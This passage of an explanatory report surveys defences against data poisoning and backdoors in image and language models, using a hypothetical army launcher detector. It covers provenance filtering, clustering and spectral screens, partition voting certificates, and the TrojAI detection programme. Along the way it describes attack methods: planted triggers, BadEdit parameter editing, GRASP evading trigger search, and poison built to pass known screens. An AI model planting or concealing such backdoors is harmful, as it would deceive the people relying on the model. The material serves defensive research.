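Hashes, signatures and logs can't show that data was already wrong when it was signed. Suppose labeller 17 works for the opponent. He opens a tile that shows a launcher, labels it "truck" and signs the result. The hash will match, the signature will be valid and the log will be in order. Even if the army checks the tile before every training run, it will only confirm that the label is the one he chose, and the detector will learn from the false label. The same problem can arise without a dishonest labeller, when a camera signs an accurate picture of a plywood decoy launcher.

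Sherman (2025) similarly argues in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council report, that existing practices such as encryption and access controls deal with many risks to AI data but don't adequately address poisoning, which requires ways to filter the data. He also advises organisations to "Know Your Supplier" by checking the security practices of everyone who provides their data.

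Labeller 17's signature is still useful after someone finds a mistake. If an analyst discovers that he labelled a launcher "truck", the army can pull his other 999 tiles and have someone else relabel them. Without provenance records, it would have to recheck all 50,000.

### Measuring what each source does to the model

Provenance can also help before anyone notices a mistake. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe what they believe is the first defence that uses provenance to filter out poisoned data. Earlier methods tested examples individually, but removing one bad example from thousands hardly changes a model. An attacker usually controls only some of the sources, so this defence groups the examples by source and tests each group as a whole.

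The developer needs a small set of trusted examples. They train one model on all the untrusted data and another without the first source, then compare the two models' accuracy on the trusted set. If the model trained without the source is more accurate, they remove that source permanently. They then repeat the test for each remaining source. With 50 labellers, this takes at most 100 training runs, whereas testing every tile separately would take at least 50,000.

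A second version works without a trusted set. The developer randomly splits each source's data, using half for training and half for testing. To test a source, the developer must remove its data from both halves, because any left in the test half would distort the result. Baracaldo and colleagues show this with a simple model that divides points on a line into two classes. The correct boundary was near 0, but poison from one source moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training half brought the boundary back to −0.20, yet measured accuracy fell from 82 to 78 per cent, because the improved model's predictions did not match the labels of the poisoned examples in the test half. Removing those examples too raised accuracy to 93 per cent, which showed that the source was harmful.

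Baracaldo and colleagues tested the first version on simulated devices that each supplied the same number of examples. With ten examples per device and a fifth of the devices compromised, an undefended model was right 50.1 per cent of the time. Filtering by source raised this to 75.4 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a model trained only on clean data. Filtering made no difference in this test once 70 per cent of devices were compromised. With 50 examples per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, filtering lowered accuracy from 85.8 to 83.4 per cent. They warn that wrongly removing honest sources can do a lot of harm.

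The army's detector would be a harder case. The rule removes a source if accuracy improves at all without it, and chance differences between training runs could make several of 50 honest labellers look harmful. The developers should train each model several times and act only on differences larger than the usual variation. They also need trusted launcher tiles, which are scarce. In the simulated test, the defence needed at least 120 trusted examples to have any benefit. If somebody has poisoned the trusted set, the comparison is worthless, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes about reference data in general.

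The method also assumes that the attacker wants to make the model worse overall. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks (2025)* points out that many poisoning attacks don't affect a model's validation performance. Measuring accuracy on launchers alone could expose a labeller who mislabels them, but it wouldn't expose one who plants a backdoor.

Baracaldo and colleagues left the problem of colluding sources to future work. If two labellers plant the same backdoor and each supplies enough examples to create it alone, removing either one's data leaves the backdoor in place. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions via Randomized Experiments (2022)* describes a method that could address this by training many models on random subsets of the data, some of which leave out both labellers' examples. It looks for examples whose presence makes the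 attacker's chosen output more likely. In tests with planted poison, at least 95 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, but it found between 54 and 100 per cent of the poisoned examples, depending on the test.

This method requires training many models. The number is c·k·log₂N, where N is the number of examples, k is the number that drive the prediction, and c ranged from 8 to 48 in the tests. To find 30 poisoned tiles among 50,000 with c at 16, the army would have to train about 7,500 models. If the formula also holds for whole sources, finding two guilty labellers among 50 would take about 180 models.

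*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) starts from a mistake noticed in the field, such as a detector labelling a launcher as a truck. The method calculates which direction of parameter change would make that wrong answer more likely, then looks for training examples that pushed the parameters the same way. Each source's score is the average for its few most suspicious examples, so a labeller can't hide 30 poisoned tiles among 970 good ones. Copies of the same poison in other sources don't lower a source's score either, which makes the method more useful against collusion. Rose and colleagues report that it worked against ten attacks, including some spread over several sources.

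Those tests usually involved ten data owners, one to four of them malicious, and each owner had a similar mix of examples. The army's sources are much less alike, since one specialist may handle most of the launchers. The developers must also save extra records during training, because they can't reconstruct them from the finished model. Someone has to notice the mistake first, which may not happen until the opponent has used the backdoor.

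The method can run without revealing anyone's data, so it might suit allies who train a detector together but won't exchange images. The NSA recommends such joint training to protect privacy, but Rose and colleagues point out that it also prevents partners from searching each other's data for poison. Scoring partners by how much they improve the model is risky too. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that one participant could inflate its measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy. An alliance that relied on such scores might therefore give the most weight to a compromised partner.

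## Screening data and limiting the influence of each example

Because a signature can't show whether a label is right, the army also has to examine the tiles. *Sanitisation* means searching a dataset for suspicious examples and removing them before training. It works only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in a way that software can measure. Some poison will probably get through, so developers can also adjust the training to keep a handful of bad examples from changing the model's answers.

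### Removing outliers

The simplest screen averages all the examples with the same label and removes those farthest from the average. It relies on poisoned examples being unusual and on the average describing the clean ones.

The ten launchers in the earlier length example average 13.2 metres. If an attacker adds one 7-metre truck labelled "launcher", the average falls to 12.6 metres. The truck is 5.6 metres from the new average and the farthest real launcher is 3.4 metres away, so the screen removes the truck first. If the attacker adds five such trucks, the average falls to 11.1 metres. The trucks are now 4.1 metres from the average and the 16-metre launcher is 4.9 metres away, so the screen removes a real launcher first.

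The army could avoid this by calculating the average from a trusted set of launchers, if it had enough of them. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar weakness in an earlier outlier defence. Without trusted data, that defence becomes much less effective, and an attacker who controls at least 30 per cent of the dataset can even strengthen his attack.

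Images are harder to screen than lengths, because two clean photographs of trucks may differ in thousands of pixels, while a trigger changes only a few. Chen and colleagues tried to separate clean from poisoned images of handwritten digits by their raw pixels, with 10 per cent of the images poisoned. Their software sorted 58.6 per cent of the images correctly, whereas labelling every image clean would have been correct for about 90 per cent.

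### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues had much more success when they looked at how a trained network processed each image. A backdoored detector labels a real truck as a truck because of its shape, but it labels a launcher with a white square as a truck because of the square. The two images should therefore produce different *activations*, the numbers the network calculates on the way to its answer.

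To use this method, the developers train a network on all the data, including any poison. They record each training tile's activations in the last layer before the output and compress them to about ten numbers per tile. They then split each label's tiles into two clusters. The software places two centres among the tiles, assigns each tile to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its tiles, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

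The software always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the developers still have to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it label the tiles in that cluster. If it labels most of these supposed trucks as launchers, the cluster is probably poisoned. A quicker test is to check whether one cluster is much smaller than the other, since clean data tend to split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. Chen and colleagues also scored how well the clusters separate, but the scores for clean and poisoned classes overlapped. Clean classes scored up to 0.11, and two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

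The clustering found nearly all the poisoned examples in datasets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. It also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, although it could have separated the digits from one another instead of separating out the poison.

In these tests, however, the poison made up about 10 per cent or more of the class. If an agent adds white squares to 30 launchers and labels them as trucks, in a dataset with 20,000 truck tiles, the poison is only 0.15 per cent of the class, and the software would probably split the trucks by season or terrain. The method does better if the agent labels 30 buses as launchers, because the buses make up 9 per cent of the 330 tiles with that label. Screening one label at a time is therefore weakest against an attacker who hides a rare vehicle in a common class.

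A subtle trigger can also defeat the method. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), clean image sets and sets containing triggers had overlapping separation scores, and some clean sets had the highest scores of all. This second result is weaker evidence about poisoning because the researchers found those triggers in normally trained models instead of planting them.

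### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examine what a trained network has learned, but they give every example a score instead of splitting a class in two. The developers choose an upper limit for the number of poisoned examples and then do the following:

1. Train a network on all the data and record each example's features from one of its later layers.
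2. For each label, calculate the average features and subtract them from those of every example. This centres the features on zero.
3. Find the direction in which the centred features vary most.
4. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction, squared.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to one and a half times the chosen limit for each label, and train a new network on the rest.

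The score of an example x is

> s(x) = (v · (f(x) − m))²

where f(x) is the list of its features, m is the average for its label, and v is the direction of greatest variation, with length 1.

Suppose ten tiles are labeled "truck" and the network computes two features for each, one for lighting and one for the white square. Eight tiles show real trucks and have a square value of 0. Four of these have a lighting value of 1 and four have −1. The other two tiles show launchers with white squares and have a lighting value of 0. The table compares the results when the network responds strongly to the square, giving the launchers a square value of 5, and when it responds weakly, giving them a value of 1.

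| Square value of the launchers | Variance in lighting | Variance in square | Score of each truck | Score of each launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |

With the strong response, the tiles vary most in the square feature, and the poisoned tiles get by far the highest scores. With the weak response, the tiles vary most in lighting, so the developers would remove real trucks and keep both launchers.

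The method thus assumes that poison causes more variation than the ordinary differences between tiles. Tran and colleagues prove that it can separate the two groups if

> d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here d is the distance between the average features of the clean and the poisoned examples, ε is the poisoned share of the label, and neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. The condition requires d to be at least 7.7σ if 10 per cent of the truck tiles are poisoned, and at least 63σ if 0.15 per cent are. The method can still work when the condition fails, and Tran and colleagues call the constant somewhat arbitrary, but a smaller share of poisoned examples has to stand out more from the clean ones.

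They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger. The method usually removed all or nearly all of them. In one of the worst cases, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate after retraining still fell from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent, close to the 1.2 per cent error rate of a network trained on clean data. A screen can therefore succeed without finding every poisoned example, as long as it leaves too few to create the backdoor.

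Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class to see whether greater natural variation would hide the poison. At most six poisoned images remained in any test. This is somewhat reassuring for a class like "truck" that covers many models. But cats and dogs each made up half of the merged class, so the test does not show what would happen to a rare launcher variant with only a few tiles.

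Spectral signatures did much worse in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which used poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The researchers specified which class was poisoned and let the defence flag about 135 images, but in most tests it found none of the poisoned ones because their features were too close to those of the clean images. Researchers still use the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on computer code.

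A more recent method looks for examples that the network learns unusually easily. Training usually reduces the loss on backdoor examples faster than on ordinary ones, because the trigger is a simple clue. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss and trains the network to do badly on the other half, which makes the remaining poison easier to find. It repeats this until a small set that is mostly poison remains, then uses a model of that set to screen the whole dataset. The paper notes that some clean examples still have a loss as low as the poison. In a military dataset, these might include near-identical frames of a parked vehicle.

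An attacker who knows which screen an army uses can also design poisoned data to pass it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) notes that screening, or sanitisation, has failed against such adaptive attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a screen with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms, because poisoned examples are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 images are poisoned, a screen that catches 95 per cent of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones will flag 95 poisoned images and 9,999 clean ones.

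| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged images, or 0.94 per cent, are poisoned. If the army deleted every flagged image, it would lose 1 per cent of its clean images, and the five remaining poisoned images might well be too few to create a backdoor. This would be a good trade-off for pictures of ordinary cars.

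Screens that flag unusual examples can wrongly flag a large share of the images of a rare vehicle, even when their overall false alarm rate is low. If a training set of a million images includes 300 of launchers, a screen with an overall false alarm rate of 1 per cent could wrongly flag 120 of the 300, whereas it would flag about three if false alarms fell at random. Deleting those 120 images would damage launcher detection more than many attackers could. Developers should therefore measure the false alarm rate separately for each type of vehicle.

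Spectral signatures have a similar problem even when nobody has poisoned the data. If the developers set the limit at 30 poisoned tiles, they remove the 45 highest-scoring tiles from every label. That loss hardly matters for trucks, but 45 tiles is 15 per cent of the launchers and may include the army's only pictures of launchers in snow.

Alternatively, people could check the flagged images. At 30 seconds each, checking 10,094 images would take an analyst about 84 hours. A reviewer who sees about 105 false alarms for every correct flag may also start approving images too quickly.

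A second screen helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it had the same error rates, about 90 poisoned images and 100 clean ones would trigger both screens, so nearly half of the images flagged by both would be poisoned. Real screens are unlikely to be this independent, since an image of an odd-looking launcher may well trigger both.

Small datasets are easier to check. If 30 of the detector's 50,000 tiles were poisoned, the same screen would flag about 28 of them, along with 500 clean tiles. Only 5 per cent of the flagged tiles would be poisoned, but an analyst could check them all in an afternoon.

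### Fifty models and a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence that doesn't require finding the poisoned examples. The developers split the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule and train one model on each part. To label a new image, they run it through every model and take the answer with the most votes. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it.

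The rule that assigns an example to a part has to depend only on that example. If the developers assigned tiles to the parts in turn, one extra tile would move every later tile to a different part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder. With 50 parts, a tile whose pixels add up to 1,234,567 goes to part 17. Training also has to produce the same model every time it runs on the same part, so the developers sort the examples and fix the random choices in advance.

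The defence comes with a *certificate*, a proof that a prediction cannot change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training examples. Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and therefore changes at most one model's vote. The worst case is a vote that moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leader has a votes and the runner-up has b, then r changes leave the leader with at least a − r votes and the runner-up with at most b + r. The leader still wins, or at least ties, if

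> a − r ≥ b + r, which means r ≤ (a − b) / 2

Suppose 50 models classify a tile. "Launcher" gets 32 votes, "truck" gets 14 and other labels get four. The lead is 18, so r is 9. Nine insertions or deletions could at worst produce a 23 to 23 tie, which "launcher" still wins if the developers decided in advance that it wins ties. A tenth change could make the result 22 to 24. If "truck" won ties, the certificate would cover only eight changes. Switching one of the other four votes to "truck" would help an attacker less than switching a "launcher" vote, because it reduces the lead by one instead of two.

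Replacing an example can count as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. If an attacker alters one pixel of a tile in part 17, the sum changes and the tile may move to part 18. This changes the training data for both parts' models, so two votes may change. A certificate for nine insertions or deletions therefore guarantees safety against only four replacements. Relabelling also counts as a deletion and an insertion under the general certificate, but if the rule for assigning tiles ignores labels, the tile stays in the same part and only one vote can change.

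The proof works in both directions, which matters because the army has only the current, possibly poisoned data. If the vote is 32 to 14 and the attacker made at most nine insertions or deletions, models trained on the original data would have given the same answer. This also covers backdoors, because the models vote on the image with the white square in it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection against backdoors assumes the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. If it would, the attack is evasion and the certificate does not help.

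### What the certificate costs

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and whose certificates cover a given number of changes. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The certificate column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50 per cent. The last column is their training time per model multiplied by the number of models, assuming a single graphics processor trains them all.

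| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

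Using more models raises the upper limit on the certificate, which is half the number of models. But each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes, and the certificates shrank on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs.

The main drawback is lower accuracy rather than training time, since the models are quick to train and can be trained in parallel. A single network in the experiments by Tran and colleagues scored 92.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.2 per cent for the vote, though the two used different network designs. In return, half the images had a certificate for nine changes among the 50,000 training images, or 0.018 per cent. A drone would also have to run 50 models on every image instead of one.

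Certificates cover many more changes if the army trusts its images and worries only about the labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images, without their labels, and only the labels are split into parts. With 1,000 models, this version kept 89.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half the test images against 392 changed labels. This version would suit an army that collects its own images and sends them to a contractor for labelling, provided the army checks that the images come back unchanged.

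Rare vehicles are the hardest case. The 300 launcher tiles would give each of 50 models about six examples, or each of 250 models about one. Many models would not learn to recognise a launcher, so "launcher" would win the vote narrowly or lose to "truck". *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar shortage in data about networks of linked items. When both labels and links were scarce and open to poisoning, the researchers could divide the data into only about ten parts and certify hardly any predictions against even one poisoned label or link.

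A certificate for nine tiles would also give little protection against a labeller who handles 1,000. However, the proof holds as long as each attacker is confined to one part, so the army could put all of a labeller's tiles in the same part. With 50 labellers and 50 models, a vote of 32 to 14 would then hold against nine dishonest labellers, however many tiles each of them poisoned. The army would need reliable provenance records, because a labeller who could submit work under other names could affect other parts. It also couldn't let one specialist label most of the launchers, since only one model would then learn to recognise them.

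### Later certificates

Researchers have since tried to get better guarantees from the same data. *Bagging* trains models on random subsets that can overlap, which gives guarantees that hold with high probability instead of certainty. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller parts and uses each part in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, both Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as they use the models that need the least data to learn. The best way to improve certificates would then be to find models that need fewer examples.

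*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) takes roughly this approach. The researchers start from a large pretrained model that connects images with text, and use descriptions of the classes along with a few labelled examples. On CIFAR-FS, a set of photographs for testing models that learn from a few examples, they report a certified accuracy of 96 per cent at a poisoning size of three, about 60 per cent higher than Deep Partition Aggregation achieved. This looks promising for an army with few launcher tiles. But the pretrained model has to be clean, and one trained on web photographs may be poor at recognising launchers from above.

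Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that one changed label is always enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, then find the fewest an attacker would need to change the overall result. On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 219 changed labels with ten models and 173 with 1,000 models of the same type. An army could therefore get a strong guarantee against wrong labels with far fewer models, each trained on more examples of launchers.

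The result covers only poisoned labels, and the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The median of 219 is also lower than the 392 that Levine and Feizi had already reached with 1,000 models of a different type, though they calculated the median slightly differently. For poisoning in general, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still consider voting among models trained on separate parts of the data the best certified defence.

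Voting may protect a model better in practice than its certificates guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested it on a language model with one billion parameters. The researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data, which records which answers people prefer and is used to train chatbots, to make the model bring up a chosen subject. In one test, the attack success rate was 35.7 per cent for a single model and 1.49 per cent for a vote among 20. The rate for the vote stayed below 3 per cent in all six tests. But the tests used only one existing attack, and an attacker who knew about the vote might do better.

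Other researchers certify ordinary training, without a vote. They calculate how far an attacker could push the model's parameters and check whether any parameters within that range would change the prediction. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who alter a few examples by any amount, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general framework that gives exact answers for unmodified training. An army could use such a method and keep the accuracy of a single model, but only if the method could handle a model as large as the army's. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) acknowledges that voting works for larger models than its own method does. Mohgaonkar and colleagues add that bounds on the parameters can become too loose to be useful after a few training steps.

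Two papers certify predictions against changes to the training data and the test image together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds random noise to the test image and combines this with either Deep Partition Aggregation or *differentially private training*, which limits each example's effect on the parameters and adds noise to the updates. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random subsets of the data with noise in the images and labels. Both guarantees hold only if the change to the test image is small enough, and a bright white square on a launcher's roof could easily exceed the limit.

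### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

A certificate shows how much an attacker would have to change before a model's answer changes. It doesn't show whether the answer is right or whether someone has already attacked the model. A classifier that gave every image the same label would earn a certificate every time. Yet a commander who hears that a prediction is certified may assume that it is correct. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Cullen, Montague (who works for Australia's DST Group) and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, partly because people misunderstand it in this way.

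This criticism applies to poisoning too. If most of the 50 models were trained on too few images of launchers and classify one as a truck, the certificate guarantees that nine more insertions or deletions won't correct the mistake. If the attacker has already inserted 200 tiles, a certificate for nine changes doesn't show what models trained on clean data would have predicted.

Other parts of the paper concern evasion, meaning attacks at the moment of use, and Cullen and colleagues say their definitions mostly fit attacks of this kind. A certificate against evasion typically covers every change to an image up to some distance. Cullen and colleagues show that this guarantee may not hold if an attacker spreads his changes across the pixels differently, and that it is unlikely to cover a rotated image. Neither problem affects Deep Partition Aggregation, because it counts training examples instead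 of measuring changes to pixels. Their warning that certificates can help an attacker find weak points also comes from research on evasion. It may partly apply to Deep Partition Aggregation, since an opponent who saw the votes would know which vehicles were classified by the smallest margins, so the army should keep the votes secret.

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but fear that a "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other security measures. That problem comes more from how people describe certificates than from the mathematics. An army could avoid much of it by stating what each certificate covers, for example nine inserted or deleted tiles for this image, assuming the pretrained model is clean.

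That assumption matters because if all 50 models start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in it can affect every vote. So can a fault in the program that cuts the images into tiles. Enemy crews can also get past the limit, because one field of decoys may appear in hundreds of tiles.

Cullen and colleagues suggest that the lack of a certificate is more reliable information today than anything a certificate can show. For the detector, a close vote is therefore a good reason to send the image to an analyst. Many close votes would probably involve launchers, because the models have seen so few of them.

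## Inspecting a finished model for hidden backdoors

Voting does not help against a backdoor in the pretrained model. The army downloads that model as a file of parameters, usually without the photographs its developers used, so it has no dataset to screen. A ministry that buys a finished detector is in the same position, and both can examine only the model's parameters and outputs.

Examining the model can also expose attacks that never touched the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a method called BadEdit, which changes a language model's parameters directly. It required only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and the backdoor often worked nearly 100 per cent of the time. An intruder could do this to a model that honest developers had trained on clean data.

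The TrojAI final report covers a research programme on finding backdoors in finished models. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and ran its tests with NIST. The programme largely left out the search for poisoned examples within datasets. The research teams relied mainly on two methods. *Weight analysis* looks for unusual patterns in the model's parameters, and *trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's answers.

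### Weight analysis

Most of a network's parameters are *weights*, numbers that set how strongly one part of the calculation affects the next. A backdoor has to be somewhere in the weights, but there are millions of them and nobody knows which ones respond to a white square. Weight analysis therefore compares the whole model with others whose history the analyst knows:

1. Collect or train many models for a similar task, and plant backdoors in about half of them.
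2. Summarise each layer of each model with a few numbers, such as its smallest, largest and average weight and how widely the weights vary.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones by these summaries.
4. Summarise the suspect model in the same way and let the classifier score it.

One TrojAI team gave the classifier the weights themselves instead of the summaries. If the suspect model is an adapted version of a public model, the analyst can first subtract the public model's weights, which leaves only what the adaptation changed. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. To handle this, the team sorted the weights in each layer by size.

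It measured the benefit using *AUC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On small networks that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one group of networks adapted from pretrained models, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, presumably because their neurons already lined up and sorting discarded that information.

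A method from the University of California, San Diego, can work without a collection of other models. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each label. If a trigger can make the classifier label any image "truck", the truck row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the others, and its weights add up to an unusually large number. Suppose a detector has seven labels, and the truck row adds up to 6.2 while the other rows add up to between 2.8 and 3.3. A standard test for outliers divides the gap between the suspect value and its nearest neighbour by the full range, which gives 2.9 / 3.4, or 0.85. For seven values, anything above about 0.57 is suspicious. A trigger that works only on images of launchers would probably increase the truck row's total by less, making it harder to detect.

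Weight analysis is usually fast. One team scored all the models in a round on PDF malware in about ten minutes, though a round on object detection took 34 hours. But weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even when the task and trigger stayed the same. A backdoor in a large network can be spread over many weights, with each changed only slightly. Reese and colleagues add that a larger model yields more features, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from.

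A buyer may not have those examples. To check a supplier's detector with an unusual design, the army might have to train dozens of similar detectors itself. The classifier would still produce only a score without identifying a trigger to look for, so the supplier could reasonably dispute the result.

### Trigger inversion

*Neural Cleanse*, an early and influential defence, searches for the trigger itself. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to many different images. The search uses a *mask* m, which sets how much of each pixel the patch covers, from 0 for none to 1 for all, and a *pattern* p, which sets the patch's colours. Adding the patch to an image x gives

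> x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The search then solves

> minimise, over m and p: average of L(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's answer, t is the label under test, and L is the loss, which is large when the model gives some other label. The average is over a set of clean images. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the patch's size, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises size. The search uses the same procedure as training, but adjusts the mask and pattern instead of the model's parameters.

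The size penalty forces the search to find the smallest change that makes the model label an image "truck". Without it, the search could cover each image with a picture of a truck, which would fool a clean model as well. Getting that label from a clean model usually takes a large patch with the features of a truck, but a white square is enough for a backdoored one.

The table gives invented results for the seven-label detector.

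| Label | Smallest patch found (pixels) | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 9 | 61 |
| Civilian car | 58 | 12 |
| Bus | 66 | 4 |
| Tank | 70 | 0 |
| Launcher | 75 | 5 |
| Armoured carrier | 81 | 11 |
| Tractor | 92 | 22 |

The median patch covers 70 pixels, and the median distance from that size is 11 pixels. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by about 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 16.3. The truck patch is 61 pixels smaller than the median, so its score is 61 / 16.3, or 3.7. The usual limit is 2, so the truck label is suspect. No other label scores above 1.4. The analyst also gets a picture of the patch and can test it on fresh images.

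This works best if the trigger affects every kind of vehicle. If the trigger only makes the model label launchers as trucks, a patch that works on all the images may have to be large, and the search misses the small one that works on launchers. The analyst then has to search each pair of labels separately, which means 42 searches for seven labels and 9,900 for 100. A method called K-Arm runs short searches and returns mostly to the labels whose patches are small or shrinking fast. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with Neural Cleanse and another method that also searches every label to the end.

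Searching for a backdoor takes longer in models that locate objects as well as name them, because the search also has to consider many possible boxes in each image. In one TrojAI round, several existing scanners would have needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, developed by a team led by Purdue University, finished in a few hundred seconds. It starts with all the boxes, then drops those that respond little to the patch.

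Some triggers alter the whole image, such as the colour filters in TrojAI, and a search that penalises size is badly suited to finding them. Later methods search over image transformations as well as patches. Text poses a different problem because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It adjusts them gradually, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words.

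Attackers can also make a backdoor harder for this kind of search to find. Researchers at Indiana University, who were part of TrojAI, designed an attack called GRASP that changes how a model responds to inputs near the trigger, so a search moving in small steps no longer finds the trigger. They report that GRASP evaded inversion methods without weakening the backdoor.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

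TrojAI ran as a series of challenge rounds. For each round, NIST and its partners trained a collection of models, put backdoors in about half, and divided the collection into three parts. They published the training part with the answers so teams could build their detectors. They kept a test part secret to score submissions, and a holdout part to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test part through repeated submissions.

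Teams never saw the test models. They sent NIST a packaged program, which ran on a machine with no internet connection, and the score appeared on a public leaderboard. Outside researchers could also enter. A team could submit about every 12 hours. According to IARPA, the evaluators studied the conditions under which detectors worked after each round. By the end of the programme, the evaluators had produced 19,264 models for the rounds.

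The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Majurski, Juba and colleagues, who worked on the tests at NIST, give the example of a model that reads traffic signs. Text models followed in 2021, object detectors and malware detectors in 2022, reinforcement learning in 2023 and language models in 2024. The evaluators published fewer example models over time, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored, because a real buyer would have few.

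The triggers also became more varied. Some worked only on one type of object, only in one part of the image or only in one colour. In object detection, a patch could make the model miss one zebra in a herd but still find all the others. One reinforcement learning agent steered a small wheeled vehicle towards a target and away from an obstacle, among other moving objects. When those objects flanked or followed the vehicle in a set formation, the agent steered it towards the obstacle instead. An opponent could create such a trigger with a few vehicles, without putting a mark on anything.

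Making fair test models was difficult because a badly trained model that keeps confusing two labels looks much like a backdoored one. Early detectors often raised false alarms on such models, so the evaluators tried to make every model accurate and hard to fool with ordinary evasion attacks. They also added the trigger to objects it was not meant to affect and labeled those objects correctly, so that the model would learn the exact combination of trigger and object the attacker wanted.

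NIST also changed how it scored detectors. It first used *cross-entropy*, which penalises confident wrong answers very heavily. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels, which did nothing to help them find backdoors. The programme later switched to AUC, which measures only how well a detector ranks the models.

### What the detectors achieved

The table shows the best AUC the teams reported for each method in several rounds. A dash means that Reese and colleagues list no figure.

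| Round | Models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | – | 0.91 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.99 | 0.86 |
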